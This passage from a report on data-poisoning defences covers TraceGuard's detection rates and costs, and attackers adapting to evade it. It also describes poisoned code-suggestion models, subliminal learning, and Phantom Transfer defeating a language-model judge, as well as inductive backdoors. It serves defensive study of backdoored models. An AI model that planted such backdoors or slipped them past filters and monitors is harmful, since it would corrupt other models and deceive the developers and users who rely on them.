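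The clean data that TraceGuard discarded could also matter. In the MP-Nav test, performance on ordinary tasks fell by 14 percentage points. The worst clean loss for any attack was 16.2%. The filter still removed 5% to 10% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets with one source, and 20% from those with several.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. The filter found only 1% of the poison from one adapted version of BadCLIP++, but the changes made to evade it had already reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 8% before filtering. Varying the wording in the text-guided backdoor weakened that attack less. It reduced the share of poison TraceGuard found to 12.7%, and the attack then worked 16.5% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% for the original version.

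The biggest obstacle to using TraceGuard on pretraining data is rare poison. In tests with BadCLIP++, the filter missed the attack at all four poisoning rates below 5%. The rates in the study by Souly and colleagues were thousands of times lower. A shared phrase or pattern that stands out when it occurs in one example in twenty is hardly noticeable in one in a million. The filter also can't be applied directly to plain text, because five of its six features compare images with text. Li and colleagues timed the early stages of the calculation on up to about 600,000 examples and found that the time grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size.

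### Poison without suspicious content

A filter that scans documents or code for bad content can catch an attack only if that content appears in the training data. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, studied attacks on models that help programmers write code. These attacks teach the model a rule for completing a command, so the complete insecure command never appears in the poisoned files, and a scan for known insecure commands won't find it. Most of the defences they tested did little. The exception was fine-pruning, which isn't a data filter because it removes parts of a trained model and then trains it further.

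Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is even harder to detect by reading the data. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a "student" model trained on text written by a "teacher" model can pick up a trait of the teacher even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. A person or a language model checking the text would find nothing wrong with it, because the trait must lie in small statistical patterns in the teacher's choice of words or symbols, not in the text's meaning.

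Subliminal learning works only when the student and the teacher come from the same base model, so an attacker couldn't use it with text from an arbitrary source. The risk is greater for developers who train a model on its own output or on that of a closely related model. A record of which model wrote each text would help these developers more than another content filter, if they trust the record and the model.

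In a later attack called Phantom Transfer, a language-model judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would cause. Other later work produced "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer or inductive backdoors in training data.

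Phantom Transfer and inductive backdoors are attacks on the data used after pretraining. Much of that data is private, so an attacker would usually need access inside the company, except where the data comes from crowdsourcing or user feedback. It is less clear whether an outsider could mount a similar attack through web text. Souly and colleagues cite one attack on pretraining in which a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. They warn that defenders can't rely on data filtering alone to rule out backdoors.
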